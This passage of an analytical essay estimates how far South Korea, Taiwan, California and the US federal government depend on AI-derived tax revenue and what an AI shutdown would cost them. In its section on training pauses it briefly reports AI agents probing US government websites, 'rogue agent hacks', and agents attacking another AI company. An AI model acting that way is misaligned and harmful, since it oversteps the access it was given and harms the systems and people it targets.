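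South Korea's total tax revenue was about 56 trillion won below the original budget in 2023, 31 trillion below in 2024 and 8.5 trillion below in 2025. In 2023 the government covered the gap much as oil exporters do, by taking about 20 trillion won from a fund meant to stabilize the currency and passing less money to local governments and schools.

The South Korean government expects to collect 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, three and a half times the 2024 figure. In September it proposed spending 820.9 trillion won and forecast total tax revenue of 584.4 trillion won, up 40.7% (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026). Parliament raised spending to 825 trillion won (about $621 billion) and passed the budget on 2 December.

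The 40.7% overstates how fast revenue is still growing. Choi (2026), in *Korea plans record W821tr budget on chip tax windfall*, gives the rise as 49.8%, measured against the original 2026 budget of 390.2 trillion won. The 40.7% implies a base of about 415 trillion, presumably a later estimate for 2026. Actual revenue had passed both amounts by the end of October. The government collected 385.0 trillion won through September, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026), and another 47.1 trillion in October, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits* (2026). If November and December bring in as much as they did in 2025, the 2026 total will be near 475 trillion, and the 2027 forecast would be a rise of about 23%.

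#### How much of it is due to AI

Tax revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 95.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier. Corporate tax accounted for 51.9 trillion won of the increase, a little over half. Income tax added 15.7 trillion, partly from performance bonuses, and two taxes that rise with share trading added 17.8 trillion.

One way to estimate the effect of AI is to look at what the government calls "windfall revenue", meaning taxes above their long-term trend. The government counts 158.5 trillion won of its 2027 forecast as windfall, which is 27% of expected taxes and 18% of total revenue. It forecasts total revenue of 880.8 trillion won, including social security contributions and other income. Some of the windfall surely comes from a generally better economy.

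A stricter estimate compares 2027 with 2022, the last good year for corporate tax before the AI boom. The memory chip industry has always gone through booms and busts, and it would probably have recovered from the 2023 bust without AI. Corporate tax in 2027 should exceed the 2022 figure by 113 trillion won, or 13% of total revenue. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out the extra income and share-trading taxes. But it also counts all the growth in other companies' profits since 2022 as due to AI, which pushes it up.

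Part of the 2027 revenue is fairly safe, because companies will owe it on profits they made in 2026. Forecasts for later years depend much more on whether the boom lasts.

#### The argument over spending it

The South Korean government wants to put the windfall into a new fund. Presidential chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik said in July that the country should not "squander" the money (Connor, 2026, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*). The government first proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won, but now expects to start with 201.5 trillion because 2026 tax revenue has also exceeded the official forecast (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*).

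The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead, but settled for a compromise (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The fund goes ahead and may use its surplus to buy back government bonds. The government can change the fund's spending by up to 20% without asking parliament, down from the 30% it had proposed. The parties also cut the fund's planned 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (조, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*, 2026).

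Saving money in a fund and repaying debt both enlarge a government's buffer against a sudden loss of revenue, but politicians find a fund easier to spend in good times. Up to about 160 trillion won could remain in the Korean fund at the end of 2027, enough to pay for a little over two months of government spending.

The fund's choice of investments might worry me more if it were only a savings account, but it is still odd for a buffer.

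Kang said the money would support three "mega projects" in semiconductors, robotics and other physical AI, and AI data centres. The fund's investments in these projects would lose value in the same event that cut off the tax revenue. Norway avoids this problem by investing its oil money abroad.

The Korea Times editorial *$562 bil. gamble on chip boom* (2026) objects mainly to the rest of the budget. Spending was to rise by 93 trillion won in a year, and about 63 trillion of that was for welfare and employment, public administration, and education. Research, industry and infrastructure together got less than 15 trillion. The editorial warns that "temporary revenues must not finance permanent expenditures" and calls the government's forecast of tax growth averaging more than 13% a year to 2030 dangerous.

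That forecast is less optimistic than it sounds, because most of the growth comes in 2027. Growth of 13% a year from the original 2026 budget would bring tax revenue to about 636 trillion won in 2030, only 9% more than in 2027. The risky assumption is that revenue will stay at its new level. Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the windfalls may disappear from 2029, while the government plans to spend over 1,000 trillion won a year by 2030.

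Budget minister Park Hong-keun said the unspent money would cover future revenue shortfalls, and that spending growth would slow to around 5% a year by 2030. The plan is more cautious than Venezuela's was during its oil boom, but it still raises welfare spending first and waits until later to slow spending growth, which governments find hard.

### Taiwan: a tax on trading chip shares

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, mainly at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Yet between January and October 2026, the biggest increase in its tax revenue came from share trading, according to finance ministry figures in *台股今年量能爆發！證交稅狂吸5583億 成交熱成國庫金雞母* (蘇, 2026).

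| Tax | Revenue, NT$ billion | Increase on a year earlier, NT$ billion | Increase, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | 1,417 | 299 | 26.7 |
| Sales tax | 615 | 127 | 26.1 |
| Share-trading tax | 558 | 330 | 144.2 |
| All taxes | 4,138 | 850 | 25.8 |

The share-trading tax brought in 13.5% of all tax revenue, compared with 7% a year earlier. Sellers normally pay 0.3% of the value of the shares they sell, whether they gain or lose. In October the main share index fell by almost 6%, but people traded more, and the tax raised only 2% less than in September. A long slump in which investors lost interest and traded less would reduce revenue far more than one bad month.

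The government had already built the boom into its target for the securities transaction tax. By the end of October, the tax had raised only 80% of its target for the year, according to 黃 (2026), in *國庫大豐收！前10月稅收衝破4.1兆 證交稅「連15紅」狂收5,583億*, so the target must have been about NT$700 billion, three times what the tax raised in the first ten months of 2025. Total tax revenue should still exceed the original budget by NT$110 billion to NT$160 billion, according to 卡優新聞網's *台股價跌量增交易熱 證交稅523億年增72%* (2026).

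AI's share of these increases is harder to judge than in South Korea. The increases in all three taxes together equal 18% of tax revenue, but people also trade shares in banks and shipping companies, and some of the extra corporate tax is delayed payments from earlier years. The sales tax rose mainly because Taiwan imported more electronics, many of them probably parts for AI servers. The rise in the share-trading tax alone equals 8% of tax revenue, so a range of 8% to 18% seems fair, although it leaves out AI revenue that Taiwan was already collecting in 2025.

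An AI boom doesn't guarantee that a government will meet its revenue target, either. Taiwan missed its 2025 tax target by NT$50.5 billion because weak home and car sales outweighed record revenue from share trading and income taxes (Taipei Times, 2026).

### California: income tax on share pay

California has the staff of Nvidia, Google, Meta and most leading AI companies, though no chip factories on the scale of Taiwan's. In December 2026 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, estimated that ten large technology companies withhold about $14 billion a year in income tax from share pay, or 13% of all the income tax that employers withhold (*California Economy and Taxes*, 2026). That proportion was about 6% in the years before 2023 and about 10% in 2024 and 2025. Share pay accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding in 2026.

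These are estimates, because companies don't report share pay to the state separately. The Legislative Analyst's Office works from the companies' financial reports and has to assume how many of their employees live in California.

The $14 billion excludes Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its initial public offering produced about $1 billion of one-time withholding in November 2026, and regular tax on its employees' shares will follow. Withholding that month was 42% higher than a year earlier, but about 8% higher after excluding the Anthropic money and the effect of a holiday that shifted payment dates.

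Withholding provides about 70% of California's income tax, and income tax provides roughly two-thirds of the general fund, the state's main budget. Share pay at the ten companies therefore supplies about 6% of the general fund. AI doesn't account for all of that, since Apple and Google paid their staff in shares long before the boom. If share pay had stayed at 6% of withholding, the state would collect about $7.5 billion less, equal to 3% of the general fund.

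Including capital gains raises the estimate further. In January 2026 the State of California raised its revenue forecast by $21.2 billion for capital gains and $13.3 billion for withholding, citing a better outlook for the stock market and for pay in technology-heavy industries. In May the Legislative Analyst's Office added $25 billion, which it attributed almost entirely to enthusiasm about AI and the related stock market boom. The two upgrades come to about $20 billion a year over the three budget years that each forecast covers, or 9% of the general fund. AI's share of California's revenue is probably between 3% and 9%.

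#### Planning for a fall

Brief, small stock market declines have done little lasting harm to California's revenue. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office found in March 2026 that major declines have cut income tax revenue by about 30% for three years. The office has since said that the market appears to be in a speculative bubble, and it advised the legislature to budget as if revenue were at or near its peak.

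The office and Governor Gavin Newsom closely agree on how much money is coming in now but disagree about how far to rely on it. By August the office's forecast for the three largest taxes was close to the one in the state budget adopted in June. The governor's January forecast built in a stronger stock market, while the office's longer-term outlook allowed for a high risk of a reversal and showed deficits of around $35 billion a year from 2027–28.

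The office has the better case on share prices, given what happened after earlier booms. But in May the governor also proposed two ways to raise money that depends less on the stock market: a permanent limit on business tax credits and a sales tax on more kinds of software. The office found merit in both. The software companies that would pay some of this money may depend on AI too, however.

### The US federal government

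AI is much harder to find in the federal accounts. The government collected $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, 3% more than a year earlier, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Tariffs had a more visible effect on that total than AI did. The Supreme Court struck down many of them, which left tariff revenue around $250 billion below forecast, while income and payroll taxes brought in more than expected, according to CRFB's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026).

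Income tax receipts show signs of the share boom. Payments that people make themselves, which include most tax on capital gains, grew by 9% in the first eight months of the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). Tax that employers withhold grew by 4%. The CBO had already raised its income tax projections because it expected higher asset prices to lead to more capital gains.

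By contrast, federal receipts from corporate tax, the main route for public revenue from AI in South Korea, fell in the first five months of the fiscal year, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026). AI may even have contributed to the fall, because a 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once, and technology companies are buying a great deal of it for data centres. Any taxable profits from that equipment would come later.

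California's figures allow a rough check on the federal total. Employers there withhold about 10% of pay in shares for state tax, so $14 billion of tax implies about $140 billion of such pay. The federal withholding rate on this pay is 22% or 37%, depending on the amount, which gives between $31 billion and $52 billion. That is at most 1% of federal revenue. Taxes on chipmakers' profits, capital gains and staff in other states might bring the total to between 2% and 5%, but this is a guess.

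### Public stakes in AI companies

Some governments own stakes in chipmakers. Taiwan's National Development Fund holds about 6% of TSMC, and the US government took roughly 10% of Intel in August 2025 in exchange for grants, most of which it had already promised. Neither stake provides much government revenue.

The best-known proposals would go much further. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that large American companies pay a yearly tax, in shares worth 2.5% of their market value, into a fund for all citizens. A fund that kept every share would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, which would share the money without giving the public any ownership.

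A government's stake in an AI company can be worth a lot even while the company reinvests everything and pays little tax on profits. It also captures rent that the company could otherwise move to a country with lower taxes. But a stake would be more exposed to an AI shutdown than corporate tax revenue is. Share prices would fall on the day of the order, or earlier if investors expected it, while tax on the previous year's profits would still come in.

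### AI dependence next to oil dependence

The first column of figures below shows the number someone might quote as a measure of dependence, and the second shows how much of a government's revenue can reasonably be credited to oil or AI.

| Government | Figure one might quote | Reasonable estimate for oil or AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan, before the 2012 shutdown | Oil: 98% | About 98% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2013 | Oil: 90% | About 90% |
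| Iraq, before the 2026 war | Oil: about 90% | About 90% |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | All foreign trade: 15–16.5% | Less, since only part was oil |
| South Korea, 2027 forecast | Corporate tax: 25% | 13–18% |
| Taiwan, January–October 2026* | Corporate, sales and share-trading taxes: 63% | 8–18% |
| California, 2026† | Tax on share pay: 6% | 3–9% |
| US federal government, 2026 | Tax on share pay: up to 1% | 2–5% (a guess) |

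*Share of tax revenue, which is smaller than total revenue.
†Share of the general fund.

The two columns differ little for the oil states, because their revenue comes from one product, often through one state company. For AI, either column can be several times larger than the other. Counting all of Taiwan's corporate tax as AI revenue would greatly overstate its dependence on AI, and counting only the tax on pay in shares in California would leave out the tax on capital gains.

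South Korea gets about the same share of its public revenue from AI as the Soviet Union got from all its foreign trade. That share is far below what the Gulf states or Iraq get from oil, but it has grown very quickly. Saudi Arabia had decades to build a public payroll on oil, but South Korea was still short of tax revenue in 2025, and most of the programmes that will rely on its chip windfall have yet to start.

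## What a government would lose if AI revenue stopped overnight

An AI shutdown could cost South Korea about a quarter of the taxes it expects to collect in 2027. No government has ever ordered one, so the cost can only be estimated. The estimates below assume that AI services stop permanently on a single day and that all AI-derived revenue ends with them.

### Why a training pause costs so little

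AI companies halted some of their training several times in 2026, but their customers could keep using and paying for AI. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stressed in its newsletter that the pause did not apply to customer-facing products. In the same issue, it announced that ads in ChatGPT would expand to 31 more European markets the following week, as it looked for new income from people who don't subscribe.

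OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also delayed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but went ahead with its annual developer conference (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Four days after the pause began, it put a different new model online (Le Recul, *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

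Experts estimate that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate its agents' attack on another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Such sums are tiny relative to a government's budget.

A pause lasting years would cost more, because companies would need fewer chips for training and investors would expect lower profits. But companies would still need chips to run existing models, so much of the revenue would continue.

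### South Korea in 2027

The simplest estimate assumes that South Korea's corporate tax falls back to where it was in 2024, its lowest year before the AI boom.

1. The government expects 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax in 2027. It collected 62.5 trillion in 2024, so the loss is 154.2 trillion.
2. It expects 584.4 trillion won from all taxes, so it loses 26% of them. Measured against total revenue of 880.8 trillion, which includes social security contributions, the loss is 17.5%.
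3. If GDP is around 3,000 trillion won, the loss is about 5% of GDP.
4. The gap is 12.9 trillion won a month. The government's new Future Fund could hold about 162 trillion at the end of 2027, which would cover the gap for almost 13 months.

The size of the loss depends considerably on which year is used as the floor. Corporate tax was low in 2024 partly because of the previous government's tax cuts, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Dogeol* (2025) points out, and a shutdown would not bring those cuts back. The table shows the loss using two other years. The 2025 figure is from The Asia Business Daily's *National Tax Revenue at 373.9 Trillion Won* (2026).

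| Corporate tax falls to its level in | That level, trillion won | Loss, trillion won | Share of all expected taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62.5 | 154.2 | 26% |
| 2025 | 84.6 | 132.1 | 23% |
| 2022 | 103.6 | 113.1 | 19% |

All three estimates leave out other taxes that rose with the boom. In the first nine months of 2026, income tax and the two taxes linked to share trading brought in 33.5 trillion won more than in the same months of 2025. If this extra revenue also disappeared, the largest loss in the table would grow to about 188 trillion won, or 32% of tax revenue.

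Revenue would fall in stages after the shutdown order. Share-trading taxes would probably hold up for a few days while investors rushed to sell, and then drop. Income tax would fall over the following months as bonuses and jobs disappeared. Most of the corporate tax due in 2027 is on profits from 2026, so a shutdown in January 2027 would hurt the 2028 budget most. Iraq had about two months between losing its exports and losing the cash, while South Korea might have a year.

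Without the 154 trillion won, the government would still collect 430 trillion in tax, 15% more than in 2025. But it has planned its spending with the 154 trillion included. Returning to the 2026 spending level would save about 97 trillion won, or 63% of the lost revenue, and most of the programmes it would have to give up are less than a year old.

### Two hypothetical states

South Korea's government is already among those that depend most on AI, so estimating the effect of deeper dependence requires hypothetical cases. The next two cases are assumptions, not forecasts. Both states raise revenue worth 35% of GDP and have savings worth 20% of GDP. They differ only in how much of the revenue comes from AI.

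annual loss = revenue as a share of GDP × share of revenue from AI

- **The 30% state** loses 35% × 30% = 10.5% of GDP a year, or 0.875% a month. Its savings last 23 months.
- **The 70% state** loses 35% × 70% = 24.5% of GDP a year, or about 2% a month. Its savings last just under 10 months.

The next table compares these cases with the oil states. The typical exporter is the earlier example of a government that got 60% of its revenue from oil and lost half of that income, roughly matching the fall in the average oil price between 2013 and 2015.

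| Case | Share of revenue lost | Loss, % of GDP a year | Savings | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2027 | 17.5% | about 5 | 162 trillion won | 13 |
| The 30% state (assumed) | 30% | 10.5 | 20% of GDP | 23 |
| The 70% state (assumed) | 70% | 24.5 | 20% of GDP | 10 |
| Typical exporter after 2014 | 30% | 9 | 20% of GDP | 27 |
| Iraq, May 2026 | 78%* | – | $33 billion† | 6 |
| South Sudan, 2012 | 98% | – | about $1.4 billion | under 5 |

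*Oil supplied about 90% of revenue, and the value of oil exports fell by 87%.
†This figure is for reserves in August, after setting aside $50 billion for imports.

South Korea's savings would cover its loss for fewer months than the 30% state's would, even though its loss is half as large, because it has saved only about 5% of GDP. The 30% state loses slightly more than the typical exporter did, and the 70% state loses almost as much as Iraq did in its worst month.

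Months of cover can mislead here, though. Iraq needed enough money to last until the strait reopened. After a permanent shutdown the revenue never returns, so savings only give the government time to replace it or spend less. If it relies on its other taxes alone, they have to rise by:

rise in other revenue = share lost ÷ (1 − share lost)

To replace the lost revenue, South Korea would have to raise its other revenue by 21%, and the state that gets 30% of its revenue from AI would have to raise it by 43%. Either increase would be very painful, but a government could spread it over several years and combine it with spending cuts. The state that gets 70% of its revenue from AI would need a 233% increase, which no government could achieve, so it would have to shrink.

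Suppose each government closes its gap in five equal steps, so it has to cover the full loss in the first year, four-fifths of it in the second, and so on. In total, it would have to cover three times the annual loss. After spending its savings, South Korea would have to borrow about 10% of GDP, the 30% state 11.5% and the 70% state 53.5%, before interest. Kim and colleagues reported that South Korea planned to end 2027 with government debt of 48.3% of GDP. The borrowing would raise that to around 58%, which is still far less than many rich countries owe.

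### Could AI supply a third of revenue, or most of it?

Forecasts for the United States suggest that AI's share of federal revenue will stay well below 30% for decades unless taxes change. The forecasts are based on estimates of the extra tax receipts that faster growth would bring, including taxes on people whose pay rises because of AI.

- **2030:** Rapid AI growth would add at most $216 billion a year, which is 3% to 4% of federal revenue, according to Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, for the Yale Budget Lab.
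- **2036:** One extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $834 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, according to the magazine Reason (2026). That is roughly a tenth of federal revenue.
- **2056:** Half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year would make GDP 16% larger, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* Revenue would grow slightly faster than GDP, so AI would account for about 14% of it.

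In the last of these estimates, which Dynan and colleagues cite, the faster growth raises revenue as a share of GDP by just 0.14 percentage points after three decades. The gain in dollars is much larger because GDP itself has grown, and a shutdown could take away most of that gain.

The gains aren't larger partly because the United States taxes work more heavily than profits. The top federal income tax rate on pay is 37%, while the corporate rate is 21% and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). When a company replaces an employee with software and keeps the savings as profit, the government usually collects less tax.

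Estimates of how much federal revenue comes from work vary, mostly because they count different things. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study (Price and Suresh 2026), puts individual income and payroll taxes at 84% of federal revenue in 2024. But about a fifth of individual income tax falls on business and investment income, and leaving that out gives about three-quarters, the figure in *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026). A later RAND summary, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), uses two-thirds.

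Price and Suresh found that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. This makes it possible to estimate how much work AI would have to replace before a government depended on it. Suppose taxes on work supply two-thirds of revenue, AI turns a fraction *x* of all wages into company profit, and the government taxes that profit at half the rate. Then:

AI's share of revenue = x ÷ (3 − x)

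Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. If wages fell by the same proportion, AI profits would supply 3% to 5% of government revenue. Their share would reach 30% only after AI had replaced about 69% of wages. Even if AI replaced every worker, its profits would supply only half of revenue, and total revenue would be a third lower than before.

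The formula leaves out economic growth, so it understates dependence if AI produces much more than the people it replaces. But it suggests that if the 70% state took a quarter of AI profits, about what South Korea takes from large companies, those profits would have to equal 98% of GDP. If it took 80%, as an oil state might, they would have to equal 31%. The 30% state would need AI profits of 42% of GDP at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one.

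All this assumes that AI companies make large profits. Price and Suresh also consider a world in which competition drives the price of AI down to the cost of running it. The wages then disappear without turning into taxable profit, so the government becomes poorer but doesn't come to depend on AI companies.

Some economists doubt that wages will shrink much. The American think tank ITIF (2026) notes that labour's share of US income mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, through several waves of new technology, and that displaced workers often found new kinds of work. This history is a good reason not to assume that wages will collapse, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of AI systems that may also be able to do the new kinds of work.

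#### How tax reform would change the exposure

Governments could choose tax policies that make them more dependent on AI revenue. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that a special tax on AI would raise too little to change the course of US debt, and that taxing investment income more heavily would do more. They cite a scenario from Dynan and colleagues in which AI puts many people out of work and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, federal debt would end up below its current share of GDP. The government would also lose far more revenue if AI were shut down.

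Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting taxes from work towards consumption and the rents in AI companies' profits, and they also recommend public funds that own shares in AI companies. A general sales tax would keep bringing in money after a shutdown as long as people had something to spend. A *token tax*, a charge for each unit of text that a model produces, would raise nothing from the day of the shutdown order. The shares held by public funds would lose much of their value at once.

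Korinek and Lockwood suggest that, at a later stage, AI systems might run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything. Those companies would report little profit, so a government could depend on AI for most of its economy's output while collecting hardly any tax from it.

Few countries are likely to get close to 30%, because most have no large AI company or chipmaker to tax. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that the vast majority of countries should worry about losing part of their tax base, and proposes a global tax on the most profitable companies to make up for it. Without such a tax, a country that bought its AI from abroad could lose wage taxes to AI and gain little revenue in return, so a shutdown would directly cost its treasury very little.

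The 30% state therefore looks plausible for a few countries with leading AI or chip companies, especially if they raise taxes on profits. The 70% state would need both a transformed economy and a government that taxed or owned AI the way the Gulf states tax or own oil.

### What a market crash would cost

Estimates of the effects of an AI stock market crash are the closest available to published figures for a shutdown. The American economist Dean Baker made one of the clearest in September 2026. He thinks the roughly $430 billion a year that American companies were spending on AI equipment, software and data centres would fall to near zero if an AI bubble burst. A 20% to 30% drop in the US stock market, then worth about $80 trillion, would erase $16 trillion to $24 trillion of wealth. People usually cut their annual spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, so consumption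 would fall by $480 billion to $720 billion a year. Together, the lost investment and consumption come to 3% to 4% of GDP (Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*). He expects unemployment would rise by two or three percentage points.

If federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion fell by the same 3% to 4% as spending, the government would lose $156 billion to $208 billion a year. The actual loss would probably be larger, because revenue from capital gains taxes falls faster than the economy does.

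Another model gives a much wider range. In it, AI works so well that job losses cut consumer spending and bring down the stock market. According to a summary by Altiorem, an online library of investment research, share prices fall by about a fifth to a quarter in the mildest version and by 83% to 96% in the harshest. Federal revenue falls by 2.6% to 17.4%, or $135 billion to $905 billion. The width of that range mostly reflects the model's assumptions, and the harshest version seems very unlikely.

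A market crash would affect California's budget sooner than the federal budget. In May 2026 the governor's office estimated that a market fall of more than 20%, lasting through the end of the year, would cut state revenue by $15 billion to $20 billion even without a recession. Jason Sisney, who works on the budget for the State Assembly, reported this in *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates* (2026).

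Past crashes did more damage. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that income tax revenue fell 30% after major downturns. A repeat would cost the state about $44 billion a year, based on the $145.6 billion that the governor expected for 2026–27. The state's main rainy-day fund was due to hold $15.1 billion, enough to cover the gap for four months. Other reserves, excluding one for schools, would have added about $14 billion and extended that to eight months, but the governor already planned to spend that $14 billion the following year.

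Income tax provides about two-thirds of California's main budget, so the loss would be roughly 20% of that budget, at least twice the 3% to 9% that AI supplies. Frightened investors sell shares in banks and shops as well as in chipmakers, and the state also loses the tax on gains on those shares. The same would happen in a shutdown, so a government could lose more than the revenue it gets from AI.

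Unlike a crash, a shutdown would also stop AI services, so businesses that depended on them would produce less. After a crash, AI models keep running, data centres sell cheaply, and a hospital or law firm that uses AI may even pay less for it. After a shutdown, investors could hope for a recovery only if they expected a later government to lift the ban, and a lender could get back only what a data centre was worth for other uses.

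The government would have the advantage of choosing the date. It could save first, warn the central bank, and decide in advance which lenders to protect. But it could not do much of this openly, because share prices would start to fall as soon as investors suspected a shutdown.

### Losses beyond the direct tax revenue

#### Unfinished projects and unpaid loans

Much of the tax from a data centre comes while people are building it. OpenAI has joined a project in southern Ohio that should support 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones. If a shutdown stopped work halfway, the builders' income tax would stop too, and local governments would lose permanent revenue they had been counting on.

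The loans that financed such projects would still be outstanding. If banks and pension funds had lent data-centre owners the equivalent of 5% of GDP and recovered 40% of it, they would lose 3% of GDP. The government might have to cover part of that loss to keep the banks open, and AI companies might also sue it for compensation.

#### Public services and lost wage taxes

A government that uses AI in its own offices would have to spend more just as its revenue fell. If AI was checking tax returns, paying benefits and answering the public, staff would have to take over, and they could not all start immediately. A backlog in the tax office would be especially harmful because it would delay revenue from taxes unrelated to AI.

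Companies would also need people again, which would help the budget in the long run. If AI had replaced workers who used to pay taxes worth 6% of GDP, the 30% state could eventually recover more than half of the 10.5% of GDP it lost. But employers would have to find the money to hire, and many former employees would have retired or lost their skills. If companies refilled a quarter of the jobs each year, the state would get back only 1.5% of GDP after one year. Price and Suresh conclude that even if every worker displaced by AI found a similar job, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. Moving millions of people back could be just as disruptive.

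These extra costs reduce the 30% state's months of cover considerably. Assume that:

- a recession cuts its ordinary taxes by 4%, or about 1% of GDP;
- replacing AI in public services costs 1.5% of GDP a year;
- the government spends 3% of GDP on rescuing lenders.

The annual gap rises from 10.5% to 13% of GDP and the savings fall from 20% to 17% of GDP, so the savings last less than 16 months instead of 23.

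### What would soften the blow

Governments in rich countries have several advantages that Iraq and South Sudan lacked, including a broad range of taxes. South Korea's value-added tax raised 79.2 trillion won in 2025, more than corporate tax raised in 2024. It even offers a little protection against a fall in chip exports, because exporters can claim back the value-added tax they pay on their supplies, and these refunds would fall if exports did. In 2025 the refunds grew with exports and helped to reduce the tax's yield by 3.1 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductors and the U.S. Stock Market Drive 37 Trillion Won More*.

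In 2024 the South Korean government covered a tax shortfall with money from other public funds and unspent budgets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Economic difficulties and a national treasury shortage* (2025). It still ran a deficit of 104.8 trillion won that year, not counting surpluses in the social security funds (The Korea Times' *Korea's national fiscal deficit surpasses $68 bil. in 2024* (2025)). The loss in a shutdown would be nearly three times the record shortfall of 2023, so the same methods would cover only part of it.

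The rest would probably have to come from borrowing. *여야, 825조원 규모 2027년 예산안 합의… 미래대응기금 신설* (이, 2026) reported that the budget deal of December 2026 cut planned net bond sales for 2027 by a further 5 trillion won. That leaves about 91 trillion. Borrowing the whole 154 trillion as well would raise the total to 245 trillion, 2.7 times the planned amount. That would be hard in a single year but probably possible, because the government borrows mainly in won and the central bank can buy bonds if investors panic.

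Having its own currency doesn't fully protect a country. South Korea would lose dollars from chip exports along with the taxes, so the won would probably fall and imports would cost more. A government can also raise only so much by creating money. Venezuela's government gained at most 11.4% of GDP this way, in the year hyperinflation began. The 30% state's gap is almost that large, and the 70% state's is more than twice as large. A trusted central bank could raise more this way while workers and factories were idle, since the new money would put them to use instead of only raising prices.

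American states can't do any of this. They have no central bank, and their rules keep day-to-day budgets close to balance, as Dynan and colleagues note. California would have to cut spending or raise taxes within months, or ask Washington for help.

#### Does the debt matter?

Baker thinks neither an AI crash nor an AI boom is a reason to worry about US public debt. If AI is a bubble that bursts, the deficit will rise, but unemployment will be the more urgent problem, and the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates, which will reduce interest costs on the debt. If AI is not a bubble, he assumes productivity will grow by an extra percentage point a year, which would make GDP in 2036 about $4 trillion higher than the official forecast. Running deficits of $2 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion would add $10 trillion to the debt over the decade, but the extra interest, at most $400 billion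 a year, would be small next to the extra income.

His argument about a crash holds up fairly well for the United States. Federal debt is about 101% of GDP, so if the average interest rate fell by one percentage point, the government would eventually save about 1% of GDP a year. The largest revenue loss in the model Altiorem summarizes is about 2.8% of GDP, so lower interest could offset roughly a third of it. The saving would arrive slowly because existing bonds keep their rates until the government replaces them. The argument also depends on investors treating government bonds as safe. They did in 2008, but they would not for most of the countries discussed here.

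A shutdown fits neither of his two cases, because a government could stop AI even if it were worth everything investors had paid for it. If AI had been doing a lot of the economy's work, the country would suddenly produce less, and prices might rise along with unemployment. The central bank would then be reluctant to cut interest rates. A one-point rise in interest rates would eventually cost the US government about 1% of GDP a year, on top of the lost taxes.

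Suppose Washington follows Baker's advice, runs the larger deficits for ten years, and shuts AI down in 2036. If GDP drops by the $4 trillion that AI had added, the extra $10 trillion of debt rises from 23% of GDP to 26%, which is not a disaster. The lost tax revenue is more serious. Reason's estimate, which assumes the same productivity boost, puts the loss at about $834 billion a year, more than twice the extra interest that Baker considers affordable.

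## Why a government might refuse to shut AI down

A shutdown that costs a government hundreds of billions of dollars a year can still be the right choice if it prevents something worse, but leaders may refuse it. Oil exporters often put off much smaller sacrifices after 1986, even though their losses were already visible in their budgets.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A shutdown is worth its cost if:

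probability of catastrophe it removes × harm > loss

Suppose a shutdown costs a country 20% of a year's GDP in lost profits, wages and taxes, and a catastrophe would do harm worth ten years' GDP. The shutdown is worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 10). If leaders count only a quarter of the harm, or 2.5 years' GDP, the threshold rises to 8 points.

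It is not extreme to assume that a president counts only a quarter of the risk. If the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years, a president with five years left in office who ignores everything after that does just this.

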